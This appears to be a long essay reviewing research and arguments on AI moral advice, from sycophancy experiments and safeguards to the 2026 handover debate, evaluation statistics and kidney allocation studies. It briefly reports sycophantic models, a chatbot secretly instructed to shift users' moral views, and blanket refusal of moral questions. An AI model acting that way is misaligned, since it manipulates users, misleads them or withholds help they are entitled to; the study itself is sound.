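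The finding applies most directly to the facts behind a moral verdict, such as whether the lease makes Ana liable for Ben's share. If a chatbot guesses what the lease says, she may stop wondering about it. The experiments on moral advice described here didn't measure whether people also become less willing to suspend a moral judgment, so that question is still open.

### When advice helps

People may follow good advice as readily as bad advice. The best evidence comes from the critical replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. If those replies account for even part of the 25-point difference in apologies, a chatbot can help people admit when they are in the wrong. The critical replies also mentioned the other person's point of view more often, which could help Ana consider Ben's side before she writes to him.

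People don't always want an adviser who agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and used it to build three AI advisers for each person. The first recommended the decision that the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same decision for different reasons. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite decision. Across eight everyday dilemmas, participants most often wanted to ask the third, in 40% of choices, compared with roughly 30% for each of the others.

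This is encouraging, because an adviser who shares someone's values but disagrees about what to do might expose a mistake. But the questionnaire may not have predicted what each participant wanted to do, so participants may have welcomed some of the "opposite" decisions. They were also more cautious about letting an adviser act for them, rejecting all three advisers in 38% of those choices, compared with 12% of choices about whom to consult.

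### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to tell people that the advice comes from an AI, but this seems to lower their opinion of the advice more than it reduces its influence. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, with 801 people, participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply affected their judgments just as much. The footbridge results are similar.

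However, a label is a weak disclaimer. Participants in these experiments were never told that the chatbot had given the opposite answer to the same question, which would be a much better reason to ignore its advice.

Paying participants for accuracy only partly helped in the film experiments. In Experiment 3, it reduced requests for AI advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six questions, and participants with AI gave more correct answers. But they still got 76% of the questions wrong, answered 16% correctly and declined 8%, losing an average of 6 cents per question, or 36 cents over the six. Those without AI lost about 3 cents in total, and anyone who had declined every question would have lost nothing.

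Nobody can pay Ana for a correct moral judgment. An institution could instead hold its reviewers accountable for their decisions, for instance by asking them to justify a random sample. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which accountability made people less likely to make mistakes by following automated aids, though that research wasn't about moral advice.

Another option is to have people decide before they see the advice. In older research on numerical estimates, which Krügel and colleagues review, people who made their own estimate first tended to stick to it too closely. That might protect them from a bad verdict, but it would also make them slower to accept a good one. The 53 people in the chatbot persuasion experiment had all rated the scenarios beforehand, and their views still shifted. Neither the estimation research nor the experiment compared people who decided first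 with people who didn't, so neither establishes whether deciding first makes people less open to advice. Recording a first judgment is still worthwhile because it shows how often the advice changes a decision, which people can't reliably report themselves. But it takes time, and the employee who approves the app's rent charges has very little.

Finally, a chatbot could list the relevant considerations and leave the verdict to the user. Krügel and colleagues recommended something like this in 2023, with arguments on both sides and a caveat, but they didn't test it. Users may read a balanced answer as approval, as they did with Cheng and colleagues' neutral replies. They may also find it less useful than a verdict. In four of the Wharton study's 20 dilemmas, people's preference for the AI fell after they read its advice, and in those cases Appiah had said clearly what to do while GPT-4 had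 been more abstract. A direct test would give some people a verdict, some a list of considerations and some nothing, and include cases where the model's verdict is clearly bad.

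## Arguments about letting a model's moral judgment count

Better training might one day produce a model that gives the same verdict on the rent dispute however Ana words it. Some objections to relying on such a model would remain, because they concern what a verdict is, who is responsible for it, and what happens to the people who rely on it. The arguments for relying on a model start from how badly people often judge.

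### An average opinion and a norm

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) raised several of these objections early, in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a response to Delphi, the model that learned from crowdworkers' judgments. They argue that such a model can at best describe what some population thinks. Yet the model outputs judgments about what people ought to do, and nothing in its training makes that description a standard people have reason to follow.

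They contrast moral judgment with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, which the scientist Francis Galton described in 1907. The average guess was very close to the true weight, presumably because guesses that were too high cancelled guesses that were too low. Averaging does nothing about a mistake that everyone shares:

average judgment ≈ truth + shared bias

The crowd at the contest probably had little shared bias about the ox. But Talat and colleagues point out that a majority of people in parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views. Surveying more people there would only measure the prejudice more precisely.

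Talat and colleagues also argue that treating moral questions like the ox's weight is a category error, because moral questions have no single verifiable answer. Philosophers who believe in moral facts would dispute this, but shared prejudice is a problem for averaging either way.

The difficulty is worse because Delphi's makers wanted judgments from people with diverse moral views. Conflicting judgments are to be expected in a description of public opinion, but a guide to conduct that adopted them all would contradict itself. The data also mixed moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is health advice, and its answer to drinking coffee as a Mormon was "you shouldn't", which presumably reflects a religious rule.

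One reply is that current chatbots don't simply average, since developers also train them on raters' preferences and written principles. This only changes the objection, because a developer can't make a principle a norm for Ben just by writing it down. A better reply is that a description can be useful. If Ana learns that most people would expect Ben to pay half, she has some idea of what Ben may find fair. So the objection allows advisory use, as long as Ana knows she is getting a forecast of opinion. It is a strong objection to binding use, in which the app charges Ben's card based on the majority's opinion.

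### Someone to answer for the verdict, and someone to argue with

A crowdworker who judges that breaking a promise is wrong can, in principle, answer for that judgment. A model trained on thousands of such judgments produces new ones that no crowdworker made or knows about. Talat and colleagues conclude that nobody in particular is accountable for these new judgments. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertion" can justify believing or doing something only if one or more people accept responsibility for it.

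*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps on whether a machine could itself be responsible. One holds that a sufficiently complex system could in principle be a moral agent, and the other that current systems can't be, because they lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

A simpler reply, which avoids that dispute, is that people can take responsibility for what a machine produces. Ana does so when she sends Ben her request. The rent-sharing company could do so by refunding wrongful charges and naming an employee who has to defend the rest. But paying for mistakes is only part of answering for a judgment. An employee who can say only that the model chose half has not explained to Ben why half is fair. The objection is therefore a reason against binding use when nobody has taken responsibility for justifying the model's judgments. It hardly affects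 advisory use, unless the person deciding uses the model's advice to avoid justifying the decision.

Ben also needs a chance to object. Talat and colleagues argue that moral views develop through debate, so people need to know which norms are being applied and have a right to contest them. If Ana consults a chatbot and then writes to Ben, he can tell her about his father's illness and she can change her mind. But if the app charges his card, he can object only after the decision has been made.

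The company might let Ben argue with the model. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tested models with critical questions about their own reasoning, and their defences stayed on topic and generally scored well. But the paper also notes that the same models fail tests of whether their verdicts are coherent, and that they qualified their positions under questioning instead of changing them. A well-argued reply is little use to Ben if the outcome can't change. He needs a procedure that responds to good reasons but not to mere insistence, and the sycophancy tests suggest that models have trouble telling the two apart.

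An appeal to a person would answer most of this objection if that person had the time and power to reverse the charge. The problem can also arise when institutions use a model for advice. A job applicant may never learn that a recruiter saw a model's unfavorable judgment of their character, in which case they can't contest it.

### Advice from a person's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed a machine that could give moral advice without needing to average anyone's opinions. They first describe how people overlook relevant information, make judgments that conflict with their own principles, and fail to act on their judgments. For example, when plague broke out in India and Zaire in the 1990s, the authorities imposed military quarantines, but nobody did the same for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which caused more illness and death. People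 who sincerely believe in equality can also have racist intuitions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, likewise point to ignorance, confusion and bias, and use kidney transplant allocation as a test case for AI that might help.

Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would ask the user what seems right in various circumstances and work out rules from the answers. It would then gather facts about the decision and recommend the option that best fits those rules, or rank several. Someone who cares about animals might ask it to find a restaurant that doesn't buy meat from intensive farms.

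The design adapts an idea from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who in 1952 analysed moral statements in terms of how an "ideal observer" would react to them. This imaginary judge knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would also be impartial, unemotional and consistent, but its verdicts would depend on the user's values. Its verdict "you ought to do *x*" would mean "if these are your principles, you ought to do *x*".

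This is a good answer to the objection about averaging, because a conditional verdict doesn't depend on what the majority thinks. But it does depend on the user's principles, which may be selfish or cruel. Giubilini and Savulescu would have experts set moral filters, such as one that stops the adviser from ever recommending killing or stealing. They accept that the adviser would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is right.

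They also expect surprising advice to make people reconsider their principles. Someone who tells the adviser to do the most good impartially might learn that this requires giving away half their income. That person could give a third instead, or decide that they don't hold such a demanding principle. Philosophers call the goal of this back-and-forth *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which a person's principles and judgments about cases fit together.

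Critics question what the design relies on. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* points out that people's values often change and that people can't always state them. *Limitations of Computational Morality* objects that artificial moral experts presuppose that moral expertise exists and that machines can have it. This objection applies more to the experts' filters than to the rest of the design, which takes its principles from the user.

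A bigger problem with citing the proposal today is that it assumes an adviser that is consistent by design. Giubilini and Savulescu had in mind software such as restaurant finders and IBM's Watson, an earlier question-answering system. A language model told to follow Ana's principles may still change its verdict when she changes the labels. Human inconsistency is a reason to use a model only if the model is more consistent on the same cases. When Cheung and colleagues compared people and models on questions that swapped "yes" and "no", the models were less consistent.

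One model can repeat the same bias in every case it judges, whereas a thousand judges have different biases. But it is much easier to run the same test cases through one model than through a thousand judges, and perhaps easier to correct the problems the tests reveal. If a model clearly made fewer mistakes than people, on cases where everyone agreed about what counted as a mistake, the argument from human bias could support even making its judgments binding. Giubilini and Savulescu propose only advice that the user is free to reject.

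### Understanding and skill

Even correct advice might leave Ana worse off in one respect, because she could follow it without understanding why it is right. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses why it can seem wrong to take someone's word on a moral question. One explanation is that people should try to grasp why things are right or wrong, which is called *moral understanding*, and use it to make their own judgments. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects this with Kant's view that people should act because of their duty and not merely in accordance with it. If Ana asks for half the rent only because a chatbot told her to, she may be doing the fair thing, but she can't explain to Ben why it's fair or tell whether the answer would be different if he had moved out for a holiday.

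Relying on a model's advice might also weaken people's moral skills through lack of practice. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) compares this with satellite navigation, which research has linked to a poorer sense of direction. Losing the ability to read a map matters little while the phone works, but Landes, Voinea and Uszkai regard moral skills as valuable in themselves. The comparison makes a loss of moral skill plausible but doesn't show that it happens. People have long taken advice from parents, priests and newspaper columnists, and a chatbot may differ mainly in being available for every small decision.

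Landes and colleagues also offer the best reply, which is that we can learn from someone in two ways. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she is deferring to him, and her belief depends on his reliability. If he points at the window and she looks, her belief depends on what she sees. They call the second way *inspiration*, and it works even when the speaker knows nothing about the subject. In another example, Rahij jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her paper, and the joke leads her to find a real error.

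So Ana could learn something from a model that has no moral competence, as long as she can assess the point herself. The question "Did Ben give you enough notice to find a subtenant?" is useful even if the model doesn't understand why notice matters.

Unlike most objections, this one applies directly to advisory use, though mainly to bare verdicts that people accept without thinking. Binding use removes the occasion for judgment altogether, which is a small loss in one rent dispute but a larger one for a profession whose members stop judging cases. It may be hard to tell deference from inspiration, since people in Krügel and colleagues' first experiment underestimated how much the advice had swayed them. Ana might likewise feel that she has thought the matter through when she has only adopted the chatbot's answer.

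### Questions instead of verdicts

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal leaves the user too passive. The user chooses some values and can then only accept or reject the machine's recommendations. If the machine stopped working, the user might decide no better than before using it. The user also has little reason to question the original values, especially when a seemingly reliable machine keeps producing advice based on them.

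Their alternative takes after Socrates, who questioned people about their beliefs instead of supplying his own. The user proposes an answer first and always makes the final decision. In between, the assistant has six functions, which in Ana's case might work like this:

- **Facts:** it checks whether the lease really makes her liable for Ben's share.
- **Concepts:** it asks whether by "fair" she means an equal split or one that reflects what each of them can afford.
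- **Logic:** it points out that she thinks Ben's promise binds him whatever happens, but excused herself from a promise when she was ill.
- **Ethical plausibility:** it sets out the main positions in ethics and warns her if her conclusion is far from common sense or the law.
- **Personal limitations:** it suggests waiting until morning because she has barely slept.
- **Carrying out the decision:** it helps her write to Ben.

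Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, defends the same aim. He argues that AI would improve people morally more than human instruction does only if it made them better able to decide for themselves. Landes and colleagues also favour the Socratic design, because an AI that asks questions instead of giving instructions encourages people to take inspiration from it rather than defer to it.

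Questions can steer people too. An assistant that asked Ana three questions about Ben's father and none about her own bank balance would be pushing her towards leniency. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent bias towards particular values or theories, but the assistant still has to choose which inconsistencies to mention. *AI Moral Enhancement* notes that the check for ethical plausibility moves towards substantive moral content, even though the assistant is supposed to present it neutrally. A chatbot with secret instructions to change people's moral views did so in an ordinary conversation.

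Even so, the design has an advantage over giving a verdict, because Ana can check whether the lease makes her liable and can recognise her own inconsistency once the assistant points it out. Lara and Deckers present a plan without a user trial, so they can't say how many people would tolerate six rounds of questions when they wanted an answer.

### One adviser for millions

Lara and Deckers most harshly criticize what they call *exhaustive enhancement*, an extreme kind of binding use in which people simply obey a machine. For example, a brain implant might direct their actions, or a political system might punish anyone who deviated. One of their objections is that a computer could never be a moral agent. They imagine a man called Geoff who is about to boil some unfamiliar animals that look like mussels when the animals speak to him. Geoff might be moved to change his mind, but they argue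 that a computer can respond only to features that someone specified in advance.

This description fits the software of the time better than it fits language models. Nobody gives a language model a fixed list of morally relevant features, and a current one would probably comment on talking shellfish. Whether such a comment would show any moral sensitivity is part of the dispute over moral competence.

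Lara and Deckers also object that moral progress requires dissent, an objection that applies however the machine works. In the nineteenth century, many people held views about slavery and the role of women that few would defend today, and a machine that enforced those views would have made them harder to change. Talat and colleagues make a similar point about the abolition of slavery and the acceptance of gay and transgender people. They call a norm derived from existing judgments "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without giving anyone a part in the debate.

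The same worry applies to advice, because a single model consulted by millions could make the same mistake everywhere. Friends, relatives and priests err in different directions, so their mistakes partly cancel out across a society. When ChatGPT contradicted itself about sacrificing one person to save five, its influence on different users might also have partly cancelled out. Making a model's verdicts perfectly consistent could therefore make this problem worse, because it would push all users the same way.

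Giubilini and Savulescu would reply by giving people advice based on their own values, with a Catholic adviser for those who want one and a utilitarian adviser for others. That would preserve differences between groups, but Lara and Deckers doubt that it would help people with different advisers reach agreement. A more promising reply is that a model can present arguments that a user's friends never would, so someone in a town where everyone agrees might encounter a serious opposing view for the first time.

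Which effect is stronger depends on how many people use the same model and whether they still discuss its advice with each other. Lara and Deckers give reasons to worry about harm to public debate, but they don't measure it. If they are right, the danger applies to advisory use as well as binding use, but no individual user causes it. Ana, for example, doesn't harm public debate by asking about her rent. Developers are best placed to act because they decide whether a model answers a contested question with one verdict or several arguments.

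### People with no adviser, and the effects of refusing

Giubilini and Savulescu observe that most people have wondered what someone they admire would do. Some people have nobody suitable to ask, or have fallen out with the only person they would ask. For them, it may be fair to compare a model's advice with their own unaided guess rather than with the advice of a wise friend or a professional ethicist. Peter Singer's account of the moral expert, which Giubilini and Savulescu quote, also makes moral advice sound fairly ordinary. Someone wondering whether to eat meat needs facts about animal suffering, health and food supplies, and time to weigh them. A chatbot can often supply some of those facts quickly.

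But poor advice can be worse than none, and a person with no other adviser has nobody else to catch the model's mistakes. In the film-trivia experiments, people with an unreliable AI gave fewer correct answers than people who answered on their own. The argument from access therefore needs evidence that the model does well on the problems isolated people bring to it. Even with that evidence, the argument supports using the model only as an adviser, because people who lack good advice still have the right to decide for themselves.

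A model may also raise a consideration that everyone has missed. Landes and colleagues mention research in which professional Go players improved after watching AI programs play, and suggest that artificial advisers might offer new ways of thinking about morality. Winning more games shows that a new Go strategy works, but there is no such test for a new moral idea, so people have to assess it themselves. Because people make that assessment, the argument supports only advisory use, but the idea can be valuable even if the model's verdict is wrong.

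Finally, refusing to judge also has moral effects. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to leave a partner who controls all their money. If the chatbot declines to comment, the partner's opinion may be the only one they hear. If a hospital refuses to let a model help with triage, a tired doctor will still have to rank the patients.

This is a good argument against refusing every moral question. It is a weaker argument for giving verdicts, because a chatbot that declines to say "you should leave" can still explain what financial control is and where to get help. It is also a weak argument for making a model's judgments binding. A tired doctor may rank patients badly, but patients and their families can ask the doctor why, and the hospital can hold the doctor responsible.

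### Legitimate authors for public decisions

*Against Moral Deference* (2026) quotes the philosophers Eisikovits and Feldman, who ask whether any reason for discomfort would remain if AI decisions became fairer than typical human ones. One possible reason is that whoever makes a decision binding on the public needs the right to do so, and accuracy doesn't confer that right. A legal scholar who would sentence people more fairly than the local judge still has no authority to sentence anyone.

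One reply is that a legitimate body can delegate, so if a parliament can adopt a formula for calculating taxes, perhaps it can adopt a model for allocating kidneys. The comparison holds only in part, because legislators can work out what a tax formula implies before they vote, but nobody can work out a language model's verdicts on future cases in the same way. Delegation would be easier to defend if the parliament first settled the contested values, such as how much weight to give to age, and could withdraw the model at any time. Lara and Deckers add that the builders of such a system might use it to advance their own interests.

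This objection is an argument against binding use by public authorities. Officials can still take a model's advice as long as they really make the decision themselves. Private disputes are different because the parties can consent. If Ana and Ben both agreed in advance to let the app decide, as people sometimes agree to an arbitrator, Ben could hardly complain that it had no right to do so, though he could still complain that it had decided badly.

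### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began arguing publicly about these questions on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that a common view inside Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told Axios that some employees thought humanity would hand over authority, and in many cases should. According to Mills, the reasoning is that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people can, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters draw a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that people should use them if the statistics show they are safer.

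Anthropic's spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight. The article also cited a February interview with *The New York Times* in which Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

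Rival executives had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted people to have agency over the future. He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

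Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the Axios report the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that he compared the issue with old arguments about autocracy, in which greater efficiency doesn't justify giving up self-determination. He also distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, gives Amodei's examples of such tasks: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. Amodei thought more automation would be desirable in many such cases and would save lives, but that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI without enough supervision. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything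 different.

Axios stood by its report, and commentators disagreed about Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record and thought the original framing uncharitable. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objected that nobody had voted for what these companies were building. The claims about employees rest on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't judge how common the view is. In public, at least, Amodei, Altman and Wang all oppose letting AI run society.

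People can test whether self-driving cars are better than human drivers because crashes can be counted and nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. It is much harder to show that a model is better than people at deciding who deserves a kidney, because nobody can count wrong moral verdicts in the same way. A superhuman ability to design drugs would not show that the model's moral judgments are better either.

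Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it differs from the distinction between binding and advisory use. A self-driving car chooses each turn itself, yet it doesn't govern its passengers, because they chose the destination. A model that only advised a minister could govern in practice if the minister always followed its advice. For moral verdicts, it matters whether the model is carrying out a goal that people have already chosen or settling what they owe each other.

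Some life-critical tasks with a clear beginning and end, such as ranking patients in an emergency department, also determine whose claims come first. If every hospital in a country used the same model to rank patients and followed its rankings, the country would have a national policy on who has priority for treatment, even if its parliament had never voted on one.

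## What a test result can and cannot license

Suppose a hospital wants a model to rank its patients and tests it first with 300 cases, each in two wordings, and the verdict stays the same every time. Most of the models in the studies above did far worse. The hospital would still have to work out what the result justifies.

The main argument for diagnostic evaluation is that failures are stronger evidence than passes. A failure on a fair test refutes the claim that a model is reliable, while a pass supports that claim only for similar cases, under the same elicitation protocol and with the same version of the model. Testing can therefore give an institution a decisive reason not to use a model in a role, but usually only part of the reason to use it.

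### How much a failure or a pass proves

Suppose a company claims that its model's verdict on a rent dispute never depends on who tells the story. One dispute in which the verdict reliably changes with the narrator refutes that claim. A weaker claim, such as that fewer than 1% of verdicts change, takes more evidence to refute. If the true rate were 1%, a test of 300 cases would produce ten or more changed verdicts only about once in a thousand tries, so ten would be enough to reject the weaker claim.

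The test has to be fair. Random variation can look like a flip, and a forced choice can make a model seem to hold a view that contradicts the reasons it gives, as sometimes happened in Elkins and Chun's negation experiment.

A clean pass is harder to interpret, because failures may simply be too rare to show up in the sample. If a share *p* of verdicts would flip, the chance of seeing no flips in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

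(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a hospital tests 300 cases and no verdict flips when the wording changes, it can be 95% confident that the flip rate is no higher than about 1%. At a rate of 1%, about 1,000 verdicts in every 100,000 similar decisions would depend on the wording. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need roughly 30,000 cases without a flip.

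The 1% bound is too low if the cases aren't independent. Suppose the researcher made the 300 cases by rewriting 30 disputes ten times each. If the model tends to be either steady or unsteady across all ten versions of a dispute, the test is closer to 30 cases than to 300, and the bound rises to about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the decisions the model will face, which tidy invented cases are not. The result may not hold for long either, because a model's answers can drift within days, as GPT-4o's did in Himmelreich's trolley experiment.

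A model can become more consistent without judging better, so even a flip rate of zero would not show that its verdicts were good. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) separates three questions that an institution has to answer before it relies on an AI system's output. Does the output measure what the institution says it measures? Does the evidence support the conclusion in the setting studied? Does that support extend to the people and circumstances the institution will apply the system to?

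The main example is a hiring system that accurately predicts how long employees stay. If an employer rejects an applicant as lazy because the system predicts a short stay, its accuracy doesn't support that further judgment, since people also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers.

Mukundan and colleagues also show why more data of the same kind may not help. Let *o* be everything a test records, such as a model's verdicts, and *z* something it doesn't record, such as whether the model gave any weight to Ben's promise. An explanation of the verdicts amounts to a set of probabilities *q*(*z* | *o*) for the hidden factor given the records. For any such explanation:

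Σ *p*(*o*) *q*(*z* | *o*) = *p*(*o*), summed over the possible values of *z*

The probabilities *q* add up to 1, so they drop out, and every explanation fits the records equally well. Without a further assumption, even a million verdicts on similar disputes couldn't show which explanation is right. A different kind of test might, such as one that varies how ill Ben's father is.

This matters less when the target is clear. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Doctors define the disease partly by signs visible there, so agreement with specialists is good evidence that the system detects it, but there is no comparable reference for who deserves a kidney.

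Researchers can claim too much for a moral test even when they include the right warnings. *EthicsMH* (Kasu, 2025) contains 125 dilemmas from mental health care, such as whether a therapist should tell a suicidal teenager's parents. ChatGPT drafted them and a mental health professional reviewed them. Kasu warns that the set is too small for general statistical conclusions and that nobody should use it for clinical decisions, but also writes that its results provide "defensible evidence for risk assessments and governance decisions". A list of a model's failures could provide such evidence, but a model that passed all 125 dilemmas could still fail on up to 2.4% of similar cases, and on up to 11% of those about confidentiality, which only 25 of the dilemmas cover.

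### Four roles and the evidence for each

The more of the judging a model takes over, the more evidence it needs. The table ranks four roles from least to most demanding. Each role needs its own evidence and the evidence for every role above it in the table.

| Role | What the person still does | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Listing considerations | Judges the case and uses the list as a check | Lists that include what matters and rarely mislead, on untidy cases from the same setting |
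| Second opinion | Decides first, then compares | Verdicts that hold steady under the setting's own prompts and don't favour whoever is asking; signs that people who change their minds usually improve their decisions |
| Recommendation | Sees the verdict first, then accepts or rejects it | Trials in which people catch bad verdicts and decide better with the model than without it |
| Binding verdict | Nothing in the individual case | An error rate on real cases that is low enough for the number of decisions, and agreement on what counts as an error |

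A reader can cross out a bad suggestion in a list of considerations, so omissions are the more serious risk. If Ana's list leaves out the chance of finding a subtenant, she may never think of it. A test should therefore measure what the lists miss as well as what they contain.

A model's answer is a second opinion rather than a recommendation when people make their own judgment before seeing it. Recording that first judgment shows how often the model's answer changes a decision, even if this turns out not to protect people from bad advice. If a hospital finds that its doctors change half their decisions after seeing the model's answer, it can then look into whether they should have.

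The accuracy of a model's recommendations doesn't show whether reviewers decide better with the model than without it. Suppose 5% of its recommendations are bad and reviewers catch half of those. Then 2.5% of the final decisions are bad, even if the reviewers accept every good recommendation. If the same reviewers would have decided badly in only 2% of cases on their own, the model has made their decisions worse despite being right 95% of the time.

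The best way to find out whether access to the model causes a difference is to randomly assign some reviewers to use it and others to work without it. As *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, such a trial doesn't by itself show that the difference would be the same for other people, tasks, organisations or versions of the model.

Binding use needs more than test results, because even a very low error rate doesn't give Ben a way to appeal the verdict or a person who must answer for it. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) mentions three practical reasons to want it anyway: the decision may be too fast for a person, too small to be worth anyone's time, or dependent on a calculation people can't do. The paper's example of the third is kidney exchange, in which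 patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors, and a computer has to search a huge number of possible trades. But people can set the priorities before the search begins, so the need for computing power isn't a reason to ask a language model which patients should come first.

### Oversight bands

Elkins and Chun propose levels of supervision based on their Negation Sensitivity Index, which is higher when a model's verdicts depend more on wording.

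| Index | What the model may do | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | Operate autonomously | Standard logging |
| 0.20 to 0.49 | Make evaluative judgments, with human review in high-risk fields | Enhanced monitoring |
| 0.50 and above | Make evaluative judgments only with human confirmation | Real-time flagging |

The limits are stricter in some fields. They are 0.15 and 0.40 for legal uses, and 0.10 and 0.35 for financial, business and military uses.

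Elkins and Chun call the bands illustrative and warn that nobody has validated the thresholds. The thresholds of 0.20 and 0.50 are simply where gaps appeared among the scores of their 16 models. Before a regulator could use them, someone would have to derive them from more data, consult the people affected, weigh the harms of different mistakes and check the result on new cases.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were the only models to score below 0.20, both at 0.18. But Elkins and Chun also say that a model's band should depend on its confidence interval, not just its score. Both intervals run from 0.03 to 0.36, so by that rule no model in the sample qualifies for autonomous operation.

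The lowest band would be hard to defend even with validated limits. An index of 0.18 means that endorsement varies by 18 percentage points between wordings, which is a lot for a system that acts without review. Steady answers aren't enough to justify acting without review either. In one dilemma, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. Under three of the four wordings, the four small models were scored as endorsing the attack every time, so their index on those three wordings alone would be 0.

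The highest band makes more sense, because a failure there leads to more supervision. A 50-point swing in a model's verdicts is a good reason to require human confirmation, wherever the exact boundary should be. A low score, by contrast, shows only that the model avoided one kind of mistake on 14 dilemmas.

Elkins and Chun's own list of what their audit can establish fits this well.

| Claim | Does the study support it? |
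|---|---|
| A specific model is unstable on the tested prompts | Yes, with confidence intervals |
| The four small open-weight models are fragile | Only within the sample |
| Open-weight models are generally unsafe for evaluative use | No |
| Chinese models are more robust | No, because origin is mixed up with size and means of access |
| Financial cases are twice as fragile as medical ones | Only as a lead for further research |
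| A regulatory threshold is valid | No |
| Asking in several wordings and comparing the answers prevents failures | Not yet tested |

The only claim in the list with a plain "yes" is about a failure. The list also shows that parts of the bands have weak support. The stricter limits for finance rest on a comparison with two dilemmas per field. For the middle band, Elkins and Chun recommend comparing answers across wordings, but they haven't tested that remedy. It is probably still worth doing, since a second prompt takes little effort and can expose a contradiction, though it won't reveal a mistake that the model makes under both wordings.

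### Who gets the kidney

Organ allocation is a hard case because the stakes are high and reasonable people disagree. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine models choices that earlier researchers had put to people. They presented the study in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

In the first experiment, each model chose between two patients in 14 pairs and answered the full set 60 times. The pairs described each patient's age, drinking before diagnosis and number of dependents. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose as most people did, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They were less predictable about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer. Among people, 17.3% of choices went against the majority. The figure for the models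 was 0.2% to 6.2%, apparently measured against each model's own usual choice.

The second experiment compared eight patient profiles in all 28 possible pairs, with 289 people and 30 runs per model. People and models broadly agreed on the two strongest and two weakest candidates. Among the other four, people tended to put age before drinking but made exceptions, for example when the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Many models put drinking first, and some applied one factor as a fixed rule. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

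The third used cases that had divided an earlier group of 150 people. The models agreed with people when one patient was better placed in every respect, but in several contested cases most models favoured the patient most people had not chosen. The models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and hours of work after the transplant, and less to waiting time.

Dickerson and colleagues then added the option to flip a coin, but the models rarely chose it. Replacing that option with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

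The team also trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Training raised the models' accuracy at predicting the same people's later decisions from 54–58% to 69–77%. A decision tree, a simple program that anyone can read as a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78%. The trained models also missed more than three quarters of the cases in which people chose the coin, and over 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where people had decided without it.

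The models' decisiveness is only partly a fault, though Dickerson and colleagues treat it as one. A hospital shouldn't give 17% of its kidneys to the less favoured patient just because 17% of people would choose that patient, and treating similar patients alike is usually good. Decisiveness does harm when a doctor asks for advice and gets one confident answer to a question that divides people. They suggest showing several plausible recommendations and how often each comes up, but if a model always gives the same answer, those frequencies would hide the disagreement too.

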